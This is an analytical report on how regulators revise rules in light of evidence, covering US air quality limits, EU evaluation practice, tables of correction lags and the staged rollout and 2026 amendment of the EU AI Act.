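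The package will affect British banks unevenly. Mok (2026) reported in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Barclays faced an increase in risk-weighted assets that could cancel relief elsewhere, while Lloyds expected to gain twice over. Separately, the Bank of England proposed in November to lower capital requirements for the largest domestically focused lenders after reviewing the rules. It estimated that its wider reforms could free £175 billion for lending, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). Because the review covered requirements that banks have followed for years, the proposal is better evidence of regulators learning than the changes to the trading rules are.

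Each of the three regulators is waiting to see what rule the others write, which gives a bank that trades in London, Frankfurt and New York good reason to prepare for none of the rules until all three are settled. None of the regulators has to report this drawback of deferral. Canadian and Japanese banks, meanwhile, have operated under the trading rules for more than two years. Regulators elsewhere could now study how much capital those rules really require and whether banks have withdrawn from any markets because of them.

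## Across regimes, how often and how fast does evidence change the rules?

The regimes described so far, including carbon trading and bank capital, are unusually well documented, and regulators eventually corrected parts of most of them, so they are a poor guide to how often evidence changes rules in general. Surveys that start from a list of rules or reviews and count what happened next give a better idea.

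### Five programmes out of 32

McCray and colleagues looked for US federal programmes in which agencies revisited existing rules. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had all told agencies to re-examine their old rules, but only Bush's 90-day review of 1992 has a public account of its results. They found 11 examples worth checking in a later summary of that review, which covered nearly 40 agencies. Lawyers, officials and other contacts suggested 12 more, and nine government-wide schemes brought the total to 32.

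The researchers first asked whether each programme had happened and whether it had changed the substance of rules rather than minor reporting duties. More than half of the programmes failed this screening. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration, and agencies had to defend 23 of them in writing. By 2004 the office had apparently abandoned the exercise.

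To count as planned adaptation, the remaining programmes had to promise a review and try to gather new evidence for it. A few failed because agencies had changed their rules without learning, and several more because agencies had learned but kept their rules as they were.

Five of the 32 programmes passed, or about 16%. They covered air quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and nutrient recommendations for people and for animals. The medicines programme was weak because it depended on busy doctors to suspect a side effect and report it. The true share of rules that agencies update this way must be much smaller than 16%, since all 32 programmes had already been reported as reviews. But the search was informal, and McCray and colleagues thought that further work might find more examples.

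In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress separated the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that had failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners. The Board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. That is a high rate, but many of the recommendations concern a specific repair, which is easier to accept than a verdict on a whole law.

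Congress imposed the air quality reviews and the Board's independence; the agencies did not ask for them. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules, and reopening old ones can look like weakness. Campaigners did not press for reviews either, perhaps because they feared that industry could better afford to contest the same rules every few years.

### The air quality standards

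The air quality programme is the fullest example. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit common pollutants in outdoor air to the level needed to protect public health, with an adequate margin of safety. In 1977 Congress also required EPA to review the limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The review requirement was a last-minute detail in the negotiations between the House and Senate.

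In a review, EPA's research staff summarise the latest studies of a pollutant's effects, and an independent committee of scientists checks the summary and recommends whether the limit should change. EPA's policy staff then set out the options, and the head of the agency decides, explaining any important departure from the committee's advice.

Congress also gave EPA more money for research on particles than the agency had asked for, and the National Academies helped plan a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. The stakes were high enough to justify the expense, since limits on particles accounted for about two thirds of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation, by the estimates that McCray and colleagues cite.

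EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* lists every decision. The table gives the health-based limits in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Published | Particles covered | Daily limit | Annual limit | Time since last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 1971 | All suspended particles | 260 | 75 | – |
| 1 July 1987 | Under 10 micrometres | 150 | 50 | 16 years 2 months |
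| 18 July 1997 | Under 2.5 micrometres (added) | 65 | 15 | 10 years |
| 17 October 2006 | Under 2.5 micrometres | 35 | 15 | 9 years 3 months |
| 15 January 2013 | Under 2.5 micrometres | 35 | 12 | 6 years 3 months |
| 18 December 2020 | Under 2.5 micrometres | 35 | 12 (kept) | 7 years 11 months |
| 6 March 2024 | Under 2.5 micrometres | 35 | 9 | 3 years 3 months |

Nine deadlines fell between the end of 1980 and the end of 2020, and EPA made five decisions. Every interval between decisions up to 2020 was longer than five years. The deadline was still useful because outsiders could sue to enforce it. EPA began several reviews, for particles or other pollutants, only after courts ordered it to.

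The evidence has not always pointed towards stricter limits. In 1979 EPA relaxed the limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, then returned it to 0.08 in 1997, according to Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023). The definitions also changed, so these figures are not strictly comparable. In 2006 EPA dropped the annual limit for particles under 10 micrometres.

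### What happened to the 2024 limit

The last two decisions on particles show how much the outcome depends on who reads the evidence. In 2020, some members of the scientific committee thought the link between fine particles and deaths was too uncertain to justify a lower limit. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air already met the limit of 12, a very direct sign that the limit was too weak. The head of EPA under President Trump sided with the first group, noting that average exposure in the main studies was 13.5, above the limit.

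In 2021 President Biden ordered a review of that decision. EPA added newer studies to its scientific summary and consulted the committee again, and this time all its members thought 12 was too high. Most recommended 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). EPA chose 9. EPA based the revision on evidence, but without a change of president it would probably have come later or not at all.

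Industry groups and states sued. In 2025, under the second Trump administration, EPA first told the court that it intended to write a replacement rule, then asked the judges to strike the limit down instead. On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the limit. The judges also held that EPA may revise a limit between the "thorough reviews" that the law requires every five years, without doing another one. Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, expects this to let EPA act faster when new science emerges. A future administration could also use the ruling to loosen a limit, though it would still need scientific grounds.

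In July a federal court in California ordered EPA to name the areas that exceed the limit by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). In August business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the appeals court's ruling (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026). The limit was still in force in mid-November (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026).

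EPA also reversed itself on greenhouse gas limits for cars after an election, and those limits did not survive. Both programmes had a scheduled review, but the air quality law also requires an outside committee to give its opinion and EPA to justify any departure from it. EPA therefore could not simply withdraw its earlier conclusion on air quality, as it did with cars in 2018.

### How often the EU uses its own evaluations

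The European Commission publishes far more evaluations than US agencies seem to, so researchers can count how often officials use them. Van Golen and van Voorst (2016), in *Towards a Regulatory Cycle?*, compared 309 evaluations of EU laws from 2000 to 2014 with 225 impact assessments for updates to existing laws from 2003 to 2014. In theory, an evaluation should check what the earlier impact assessment predicted, and the next impact assessment should build on the evaluation. Only 10 of the evaluations (3%) used an impact assessment, and only 33 of the impact assessments (15%) used an evaluation. Officials could use an evaluation in an impact assessment only if it was finished before they started on the assessment.

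Often there was no evaluation to use. *Closing the regulatory cycle?* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) found that coverage was patchy, with no clear upward trend, and that the Commission mostly evaluated laws when it had a legal duty to do so. By the end of 2012 it had evaluated a third of the major laws adopted from 2000 to 2002. If the same share held for the laws behind the 225 impact assessments, about 75 of them had an evaluation to draw on, and officials used it in fewer than half of those cases. This rough estimate suggests that officials often lacked evaluations and also left many of the available ones unused.

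Later figures are better. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) found that six of the 29 impact assessments it checked, from 2014 to 2016 in four Commission departments, ignored earlier reviews for no apparent reason. The Commission's internal scrutiny board reported that 75% of the impact assessments it checked in 2017 followed the rule to evaluate first, up from 50% a year earlier. But referring to an evaluation is a much lower standard than following its advice.

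One example in the audit comes from the diesel case. In November 2013, Commission officials acknowledged in a review of vehicle approval rules that the laboratory test might not represent real driving, so that emissions on the road exceeded the limits. Two months later, the Commission published an impact assessment for a proposal on vehicle emissions that did not take this into account. The Volkswagen scandal broke in September 2015.

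### Review clauses and their timing

Review clauses are common in EU law. The European Court of Auditors found them in 32 of the 34 laws it sampled from 2014 to 2016. But the Commission delivered 69 of 85 required reviews late, and it seldom explained why. The average delay was just over a year, and 16 months for full evaluations. In 79 of 88 finished reviews, the Commission clearly stated what it would do next. Within six months, Parliament's committees had taken up only 17 of 77 reports, and the Council's working parties had taken up 27.

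The Commission's guidance advises against evaluating a law before there are three full years of data. Parliament and the Council then take 17 months on average to pass a law. If the Commission follows its guidance and the amendment passes at that average pace, correcting an EU law takes at least 53 months, even if evaluation and drafting are instant and firms get no time to adapt. If the evaluation is delayed by 16 months, the total rises to 69 months. The GDPR's first evaluation came after only 25 months, which helps to explain why the Commission thought it too early to amend the law.

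The auditors also warned that when officials prepare an evaluation in parallel with an impact assessment, the evaluators may lose independence or finish too late to be useful. Timing reduced the value of both completed parallel evaluations in their sample. The medical device evaluation of December 2025 raises a similar concern because the Commission published it on the same day as its proposal.

### Why good evaluations go unused

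In *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission*, Van Voorst and Zwaan tested whether the Commission ignores evaluations when powerful groups dislike the findings. They started with 313 evaluations and selected 12 that were of good quality, recommended clear changes to the law and appeared between 2008 and 2012. They then used official documents and 19 interviews to study three of the 12 that the Commission had used to different degrees.

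| Evaluation | What the Commission proposed | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and plant material | Changes in line with all eight recommendations | Parliament and small seed producers |
| Cooperation between consumer authorities | Five of seven recommendations | Most national governments, on some points |
| Animal welfare | No new law | Some governments, farmers and animal rights groups |

The Commission went ahead with the first two proposals despite considerable opposition. In the seeds case, the responsible unit had no contact with Parliament and was surprised when Parliament rejected the proposal in 2014. In the animal welfare case, interviewees did not think opposition had blocked the law. The Commission that took office in November 2014 wanted to legislate less and concentrate on a few priorities, such as the economy and migration, and animal welfare was not among them. One interviewee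 said people at the top of the Commission almost never read such reports.

Van Voorst and Zwaan concluded that a subject's low political priority, combined with a general wish to produce fewer laws, is enough for a good evaluation to go unused. Three cases from one department cannot establish this firmly. The seeds case also shows a gap in the figures on evaluation use, because the Commission followed every recommendation but the law stayed the same after Parliament rejected the changes.

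Britain has a similar problem. Government departments must often carry out post-implementation reviews to check whether a regulation still works. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence behind British regulations, says it has seen many reviews that recommended a change on good evidence but led to nothing (RPC's *From review to reform* (2026)). It wants each recommendation to have a named official, a timetable and a way of tracking progress. The Committee gives no count, so Britain can't be compared with the EU. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2022* (2022) calls such evaluations "heavily underutilised" across EU member states.

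### The cases side by side

By comparison, the cases from the earlier sections look unusually good. In most of them, regulators revised the rules based on evidence, though many of these revisions took a long time. The table lists the cases by learning lag, with unfinished cases and those without a measurable lag at the end. It includes the first change to the US particle limits, with the lag measured between publication dates.

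| Rule or flaw | First binding stage | Outcome | Learning lag (months) | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank liquidity ratio | January 2015 | Evidence-based revision (with some doubt) and a deferral | 0 | Looser |
| Audits of large companies' controls (section 404) | November 2004 | Evidence-based revision | 36 | Looser |
| EU carbon caps too high | January 2005 | Evidence-based revision | 36 | Tighter |
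| Bank leverage ratio, cleared trades | January 2018 | Evidence-based revision | 60 | Looser |
| California's electric car mandate | January 1998 (test fleet) | Deferral, then evidence-based revision, partly forced by a court | 75 | Looser |
| EU carbon caps set by governments | January 2005 | Evidence-based revision | 96 | Tighter |
| GDPR cross-border cases | May 2018 | Evidence-based revision | 106 | Stricter for authorities |
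| EU carbon supply fixed whatever the demand | January 2005 | Deferral, then evidence-based revision | 168 | Tighter |
| US particle limits | April 1971 | Evidence-based revision | 194 | Aimed at smaller particles |
| EU diesel test | January 2000 | Lock-in, then evidence-based revision | 212 | Tighter |
| US approval of metal hips | 1976 | Lock-in until 2016 | About 480 | Tighter |
| EU medical devices | May 2021 | Four deferrals, revision proposed | At least 66 | Mostly looser |
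| GDPR duties in the Digital Omnibus | May 2018 | Revision proposed, evidence mixed | At least 102 | Mostly looser |
| Section 404, small companies | Never | Six deferrals, then revision without new evidence | – | Exempt |
| EU bank trading rules | Due January 2027 | Deferrals and temporary revisions | – | Looser |
| US greenhouse gas limits for cars | 2017 models | Revision without new evidence | – | Repealed |
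| EU sustainability reporting | 2024 financial year | Deferral, then revision without new evidence | – | Looser |

The median lag of the eleven completed corrections is 96 months, or eight years. Including the two unfinished revisions would put the median between 96 and 106 months, however long they take.

### Power to amend

None of the five fastest corrections required a new law, but neither did the three slowest, so being able to act without one does not guarantee speed. Where it is reasonably clear when officials recognised a flaw, we can separate the time they took to notice it from the time they took to fix it.

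| Correction (months, rounded) | To recognition | Recognition to application | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon caps too high | 16 | 20 | No |
| Section 404 audits | 6 | 30 | No |
| California's mandate | 29 | 46 | No |
| Leverage ratio | 7 | 53 | No |
| Carbon caps set by governments | 22 | 74 | Yes |
| Fixed carbon supply | 94 | 74 | Yes |
| Diesel test | 132 | 80 | No |
| GDPR cross-border cases | 25 | 81 | Yes |

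The three corrections that needed a new EU law took 74 to 81 months from recognition, although the flaws were very different. Of the other five, four took 20 to 53 months and the diesel test took 80, most of which passed before anyone made a formal proposal. As in the debate on ossification, counting only the time from proposal to adoption would miss much of the delay. Even for the three new laws, that step took less than half the time.

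### Measured outcomes and a binding first stage

Regulators noticed flaws quickly when firms had to supply data about the thing the rule was meant to control. Plants in the carbon market and company auditors both supplied such data in the first year. Firms also had to supply data from the diesel test, but it measured the wrong thing, and officials took eleven years to formally acknowledge the problem. For medical devices, the Commission had good data on certifiers but not on patients. Despite good data, regulators took 94 months to recognise that the fixed supply of carbon allowances was a flaw, because it did no visible damage until the recession.

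A first stage doesn't always have to be binding for regulators to learn from it. Bank regulators corrected the liquidity ratio during its observation period, before it became binding. This kind of trial works if the regulator can compel honest answers and needs only figures that firms already have. It is much less likely to reveal evasion, such as the window-dressing around the leverage ratio. When a stage binds only some firms, regulators also learn little about the rest, such as the small companies that never had to file an auditor's attestation under section 404.

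### Parameters and architecture

A parameter is a number or formula inside a rule, such as a cap or a test temperature. The architecture is the arrangement around it, including who decides, what the regulator measures and which firms need a certificate. Changing a parameter usually upsets fewer people than changing the architecture, so it should be faster.

Comparisons within a single regime support this, since the politics and the industry are roughly the same. The Commission lowered Europe's carbon caps in 36 months, but moving the power to set them from national governments to the EU took 96 months. Under the medical device rules, the Commission relaxed the schedule for reassessing notified bodies about 18 months after the rules began to apply, but the plan to end five-year certificates is still before Parliament and the Council after 66 months. Under the GDPR, the Commission issued new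 standard contract terms after 37 months, compared with 106 months for the cross-border procedure.

These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect, because the easier changes were also the ones the Commission could make without a new law. The particle limits are a better test, since EPA can change both the numbers and the kind of particle by regulation. Both kinds of change took about equally long. EPA took 16 and then 10 years to switch to smaller particles, and it kept the annual limit for the smallest ones at 15 µg/m³ for 15 and a half years and at 12 µg/m³ for another 11. Changing a number can be as contentious as changing a design when it costs industry billions.

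Rules also seem to change faster when someone must decide by a set date. The carbon caps expired at the end of 2007, so governments and the Commission had to write new ones whether or not they had learned anything. The Basel Committee had promised to finish its changes to the liquidity ratio by mid-2013. The two slowest corrections had no deadline. The EU law that told the Commission to keep the diesel test under review gave no date, and Congress set none for the devices that entered the US market by the lighter route.

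### Politics, crisis and lobbying

Besides evidence, a change of government can explain why a rule is reopened and which way it changes. This explanation best fits the US limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and it partly fits the 2024 limit on particles. It fits the carbon market badly, because the Commission cut the caps against the wishes of the governments concerned. In the EU, political priorities seem mainly to determine which evaluations officials act on, as in the animal welfare case.

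A crisis can also cause rule changes that people attribute to evidence. The Volkswagen scandal pushed governments into binding limits on road emissions within weeks, but only because experts had already developed a road test. Without such preparation, the rules that follow a scandal may depend on people who aren't ready to apply them, as when the medical device regulations that followed the breast implant scandal relied on unprepared certifiers.

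Lobbying is harder to dismiss because regulators tended to ease rules for firms faster than they tightened them. The four completed corrections that eased rules took 0, 36, 60 and 75 months, while the five that tightened them took 36, 96, 168, 212 and about 480 months. If regulators simply followed the evidence, there would be no obvious reason for this difference.

There are more innocent explanations. An unworkable requirement shows up as soon as firms try to comply, while harm to health or the climate can take years to measure. The regulators behind the four loosened rules could also act without a legislature. But firms have another advantage, because they know their own costs and will pay to document them, while people who breathe exhaust fumes rarely pay for road tests. Governments add to the imbalance, since the OECD reports that EU countries most often evaluate administrative burdens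 and competition issues. Better data on costs would speed up the loosening of rules even without misleading lobbying.

Industry pressure does not always change rules quickly, though. Device makers have wanted lighter rules for years and businesses have pressed for changes to the GDPR, but neither revision has become law. Parliament and the Council must agree on both, a requirement that delays corrections but may also protect rules from lobbying.

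### How far the comparison can be trusted

Eleven corrections are too few to separate these causes, and they come from only eight regimes, since three concern the carbon market and two concern the Basel standards. The conditions that help also tend to occur together. Bank supervisors can demand data, change formulas without a new law and agree on technical details away from public attention, so their speed could come from any of these. The results can also depend on a single case. If the carbon caps were left out, every remaining tightening would have taken eight years or more.

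The lags also depend on the chosen start dates. The diesel lag is counted from January 2000, but the gap between laboratory and road emissions widened most under later standards, so a later start would shorten the lag by several years. Some of the labels are also debatable, particularly the liquidity ratio's.

The largest bias probably comes from which rules researchers write about. Cases with a scandal, a lawsuit or a successful repair leave plenty of documents. A flawed rule that nobody has evaluated has no date of recognition, so it cannot appear in a table of learning lags. After ten years or more, the Commission had evaluated only a third of its major laws from the start of the century, so the eight-year median probably underestimates the lag for technical rules in general.

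## What has the staged rollout of the EU AI Act shown so far?

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has been in force for 28 months, while a typical correction in the earlier cases took eight years. Legislators have already amended it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the rules for high-risk AI systems before those rules had applied to anyone.

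The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, and imposes transparency rules elsewhere, such as marking AI-generated images. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

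| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring, and a duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines; rules on national authorities and notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
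| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have at least one regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |

### How general-purpose models got into the text

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product safety law, which assumes that every product has a purpose. This suits hiring software, whose developer can list what might go wrong when it ranks applicants, but a language model can draft poems, computer code and medical advice, so a law organised by purpose had no obvious place for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the text, and the two institutions later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Lewis and colleagues treat this as a clear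 case of technology outpacing the law, because these models might have escaped enforcement altogether.

If the Act had passed a year or two earlier, adding duties on general-purpose models would have been much harder. The Commission would have needed to propose a new law, since a delegated act can't add a whole chapter of duties, and developers could have argued that the Act deserved a chance to work first. The duties began to apply 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. In the earlier cases, the three corrections that needed a new EU law took between 74 and 81 months from official recognition of the flaw. At that pace, the duties would have started in 2029.

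The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the carbon market corrections included years when the EU had promised not to change the rules. The 2026 amendment also shows that EU legislators can change the Act quickly, at least when a deadline is close and the change mainly gives firms more time. Imposing new duties on some of the world's richest companies would have met more resistance. Still, legislators caught the gap mainly because their work was unfinished when the technology changed, and they can't count on that again.

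### Late standards and missing authorities

The high-risk requirements are broad. For example, a provider must make its system accurate and robust, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds. The Commission expected harmonised standards to supply the detail. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August.

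The first standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider follows to keep its systems compliant. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. Firms could rely on it once the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the request. The other standards were still under development in October.

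National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the Act, and many missed the deadline, according to the head of the TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies, quoted in Euronews (2025). Without those authorities, nobody could appoint notified bodies, so the certification system could not fully function. Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* treats this as the more serious of the two delays. Standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways, but the Act cannot work without national enforcers.

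Caroli is right about the law, but small firms may in practice have to wait for a standard. A large developer can pay lawyers and engineers to show that its own methods meet a vague requirement, and a small one may not be able to. Certifiers are also in short supply, as they have been under the medical device rules. The most recent designation of a notified body under those rules took 745 days, and at that pace a body that applied today would not be ready by August 2028.

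To speed this up, the amendment lets notified bodies that already certify products under other EU laws assess AI in those products for 18 months, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for such products apply, so these bodies will still need an ordinary designation.

### What the amendment changed

The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, alongside the bill that would amend the GDPR. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The process took just over eight months, about half the usual time. The amendment took effect six days before the main high-risk requirements were due to apply.

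| Subject | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | Deferral of 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Deferral of 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 | Deferral of 4 months |
| National sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 | Deferral of 12 months |
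| AI literacy | Firms must ensure that staff have enough | Firms must take measures to support it | Evidence-based revision, on thin evidence |
| Intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban | Evidence-based revision, with some doubt |
| Meaning of "safety component" | Wider | Narrower | Revision without new evidence |
| AI in machinery | Mostly under the AI Act | Mostly under machinery law | Revision without new evidence |

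Legislators explained the deferrals in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), writing that experience with the parts of the Act already in force could inform the parts still to come. But the experience they cited was that standards, national authorities and certification arrangements were late, which is evidence only about readiness.

The change to the duty on AI literacy, meaning staff knowledge of how AI works and what can go wrong, did draw on experience with a rule that already bound firms. The duty had applied since February 2025, and legislators cited complaints from firms and data on the burden for small ones. They cited nothing on whether employees had come to understand AI better. The change took effect about 18 months after the duty did.

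The new bans came 22 months after the first eight. In the recitals, legislators explain that apps that "undress" people in photographs had spread since they adopted the Act. They do not mention a study of how the existing bans had worked. To justify a ban, they mainly needed to know that a harm existed and that the Act did not clearly cover it, and they had learned something about both since 2024. By a stricter standard, this might still count as a revision without new evidence. They also drafted the ban to fit the problem, covering both apps intended to make such images and general image generators that can predictably be made to produce them and lack reasonable safeguards.

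The narrower definition of a safety component decides which AI in a product counts as high-risk. In a lift, for example, AI that stops the doors from closing on a passenger's hand is a safety component under the new wording. AI that predicts which floor people will want, to shorten the wait, is not, because it only makes the lift more efficient. This distinction may well be sensible, but legislators drew it by rereading their own text, since no firm had yet had to apply the old definition. Their reason for moving machinery, a possible overlap between two laws, also came from reading the law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

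### Prudent sequencing or bought time?

The case for the deferral is that requirements are hard to meet, and harder to enforce, when the standards are unfinished and no certifiers have been appointed. The EU had already tried to apply its medical device rules before the certifiers were ready and had to change the dates four times. Bank regulators also revised their liquidity ratio before it became binding.

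The comparison with the liquidity ratio is limited because banks reported trial results, while the AI Act does not require developers of future high-risk systems to do so. The Commission will therefore learn about the progress of standards during the extra 16 months, but not much about the systems unless firms volunteer the information.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the deferral is not a solution. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that most of its problems come from its design. The standards are supposed to apply across all sectors, so one that suits hospitals may be almost useless to police forces or schools. A product may also need to pass assessments under several laws, and few notified bodies can handle them all. Raposo thinks the amendment leaves these problems unresolved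 for longer, but praises the ban on intimate images because legislators identified a specific problem and fixed it.

Both readings are partly right, and they differ mostly on what firms and officials will do with the extra time. If most of the standards are ready well before December 2027, the deferral will look prudent. Raposo's complaint about horizontal standards is harder to judge, because the only one in use covers quality management, where sectors probably differ least. However, the amendment leaves most of the design unchanged, and anyone could have seen without waiting for evidence that several assessments could overlap. Legislators did address part of that problem by letting a single certifier handle the combined assessment.

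The deferral also has a drawback that neither reading emphasises. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, one unit on the market is enough, so a firm that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without new certification. Every month of deferral lets more systems qualify. This kind of exemption may matter less for software than it did for American medical devices, because developers update software often, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid updates that would count as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

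Firms that had not prepared for August 2026 benefited from the deferral, and they may now expect another. A further change is possible before the new date, because the Commission plans to finish a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of its digital laws in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. But one deferral is too few to establish a pattern, and the new dates are fixed in the Act, so only another law can change them.

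### How evidence should travel from firms to the Commission

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out in advance how the Act's regulators might learn from practice. It divides those involved into three levels. Firms are at the bottom, and they find out which requirements work by having to comply with them. The Commission is at the top because it can propose changes to the Act or amend parts of it. Between them are national authorities, notified bodies, standards bodies, the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models) and the AI Board, where national governments sit. These bodies have to collect results from many firms, since one firm's experience is too weak a signal to change a law.

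*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) describes the path as five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. One author works at the AI Office. A Portuguese firm that sells software for shortlisting job applicants, for example, would first have to turn the Act's wording on bias into a test, perhaps by comparing how often the software shortlists equally qualified men and women (map). It would then run the test (assess) and send the results to the national authority (report). Officials would compare them with results from other firms and countries (learn), and the Commission would update its guidance, a standard or the Act itself (adapt).

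Their most useful point is that each of the first three stages produces knowledge that a compliance file can miss. A firm's file might record that its software shortlisted 30% of the men and 27% of the women, but not that its engineers and lawyers spent two months arguing over whether a three-point gap is acceptable, because nobody has settled a threshold. That argument would be more valuable to the people writing the standards than the result.

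The evidence could get lost in several places. Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies and departments in Ireland that supervise the product laws linked to the Act, plus nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. They found it unclear whether a problem with AI in a medical device, for example, should reach the AI Office through the group that coordinates device regulators or through the national AI authority. Firms may also test for the same thing in incompatible ways, leaving officials with results they cannot compare. Lewis and colleagues suggest using the EU's existing open data practices to share what authorities learn.

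Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think some legal uncertainty is necessary, because firms, auditors and officials discover what a requirement means by arguing about real systems, and fixing the details too early would cut this short. Their argument makes the late standards look less bad, and it is a fair description of how lock-in might begin. But standards cannot wait indefinitely for experience if firms are waiting for standards before they gain any. Once the high-risk requirements apply, a provisional standard with a deadline for revision would let firms gain experience and let that experience shape the standard. All these papers describe how learning could work, and *MARLA* adds two pilot cases, but the high-risk stage has not yet produced the evidence needed to test their accounts.

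### The Act's own means of learning

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. The Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the aims of sandboxes. Under the original timetable, the first national sandboxes were due on the same day as the main high-risk requirements, so they could not have informed them. Under the amended timetable, the sandboxes are due four months before the requirements for high-risk uses and a year before those for products. Four months is hardly enough to run a trial, but the new order is better. The amendment also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller firms.

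Sandboxes may not attract many participants. Raposo points out that a firm acting in good faith escapes fines but remains liable for any harm, and gets little else in return for letting officials look closely at its work. Financial regulators have used sandboxes for about a decade, but Buscemi and colleagues cite a review that found little evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to better regulation. They recommend that authorities keep negative results and decide in advance what their objectives are and how findings can reach the people who write the rules.

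The Act's review clause requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of bans and high-risk uses need changing, and to evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules but kept that deadline. Under the original dates, evaluators would have had 36 months of experience with the rules for high-risk uses and 24 months with those for products. Now they will have 20 and 12. Under the Commission's own guidance, an evaluation should have three full years of data. The deferral also delays two sources of that data, monitoring of high-risk systems after sale and reports of serious incidents, because no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

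The Commission can make smaller corrections through delegated acts. It can use them to change the criteria for general-purpose models, the list of high-risk uses and the required documentation. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. They have three months to block each act, instead of the usual two, and can extend this by another three.

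General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It relies on a code of practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The code is easier to revise than a standard or a law, but it gives signatories less legal protection, because following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited.

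A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. It could supply the outside judgement that US air quality reviews get from their scientific committee, although the Commission does not have to explain itself to the panel in the same way. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the people who gather evidence about the Act report to the institution that decides whether to change it. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In the recitals, legislators asked the Commission to give the Office enough people and money, but did not set a figure.

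### The first test of the rules on general-purpose models

The stage for general-purpose models has produced the most direct experience so far. For its first year, from August 2025, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office gained the power to compel them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. These could become a steady source of evidence that does not depend on what developers choose to disclose.

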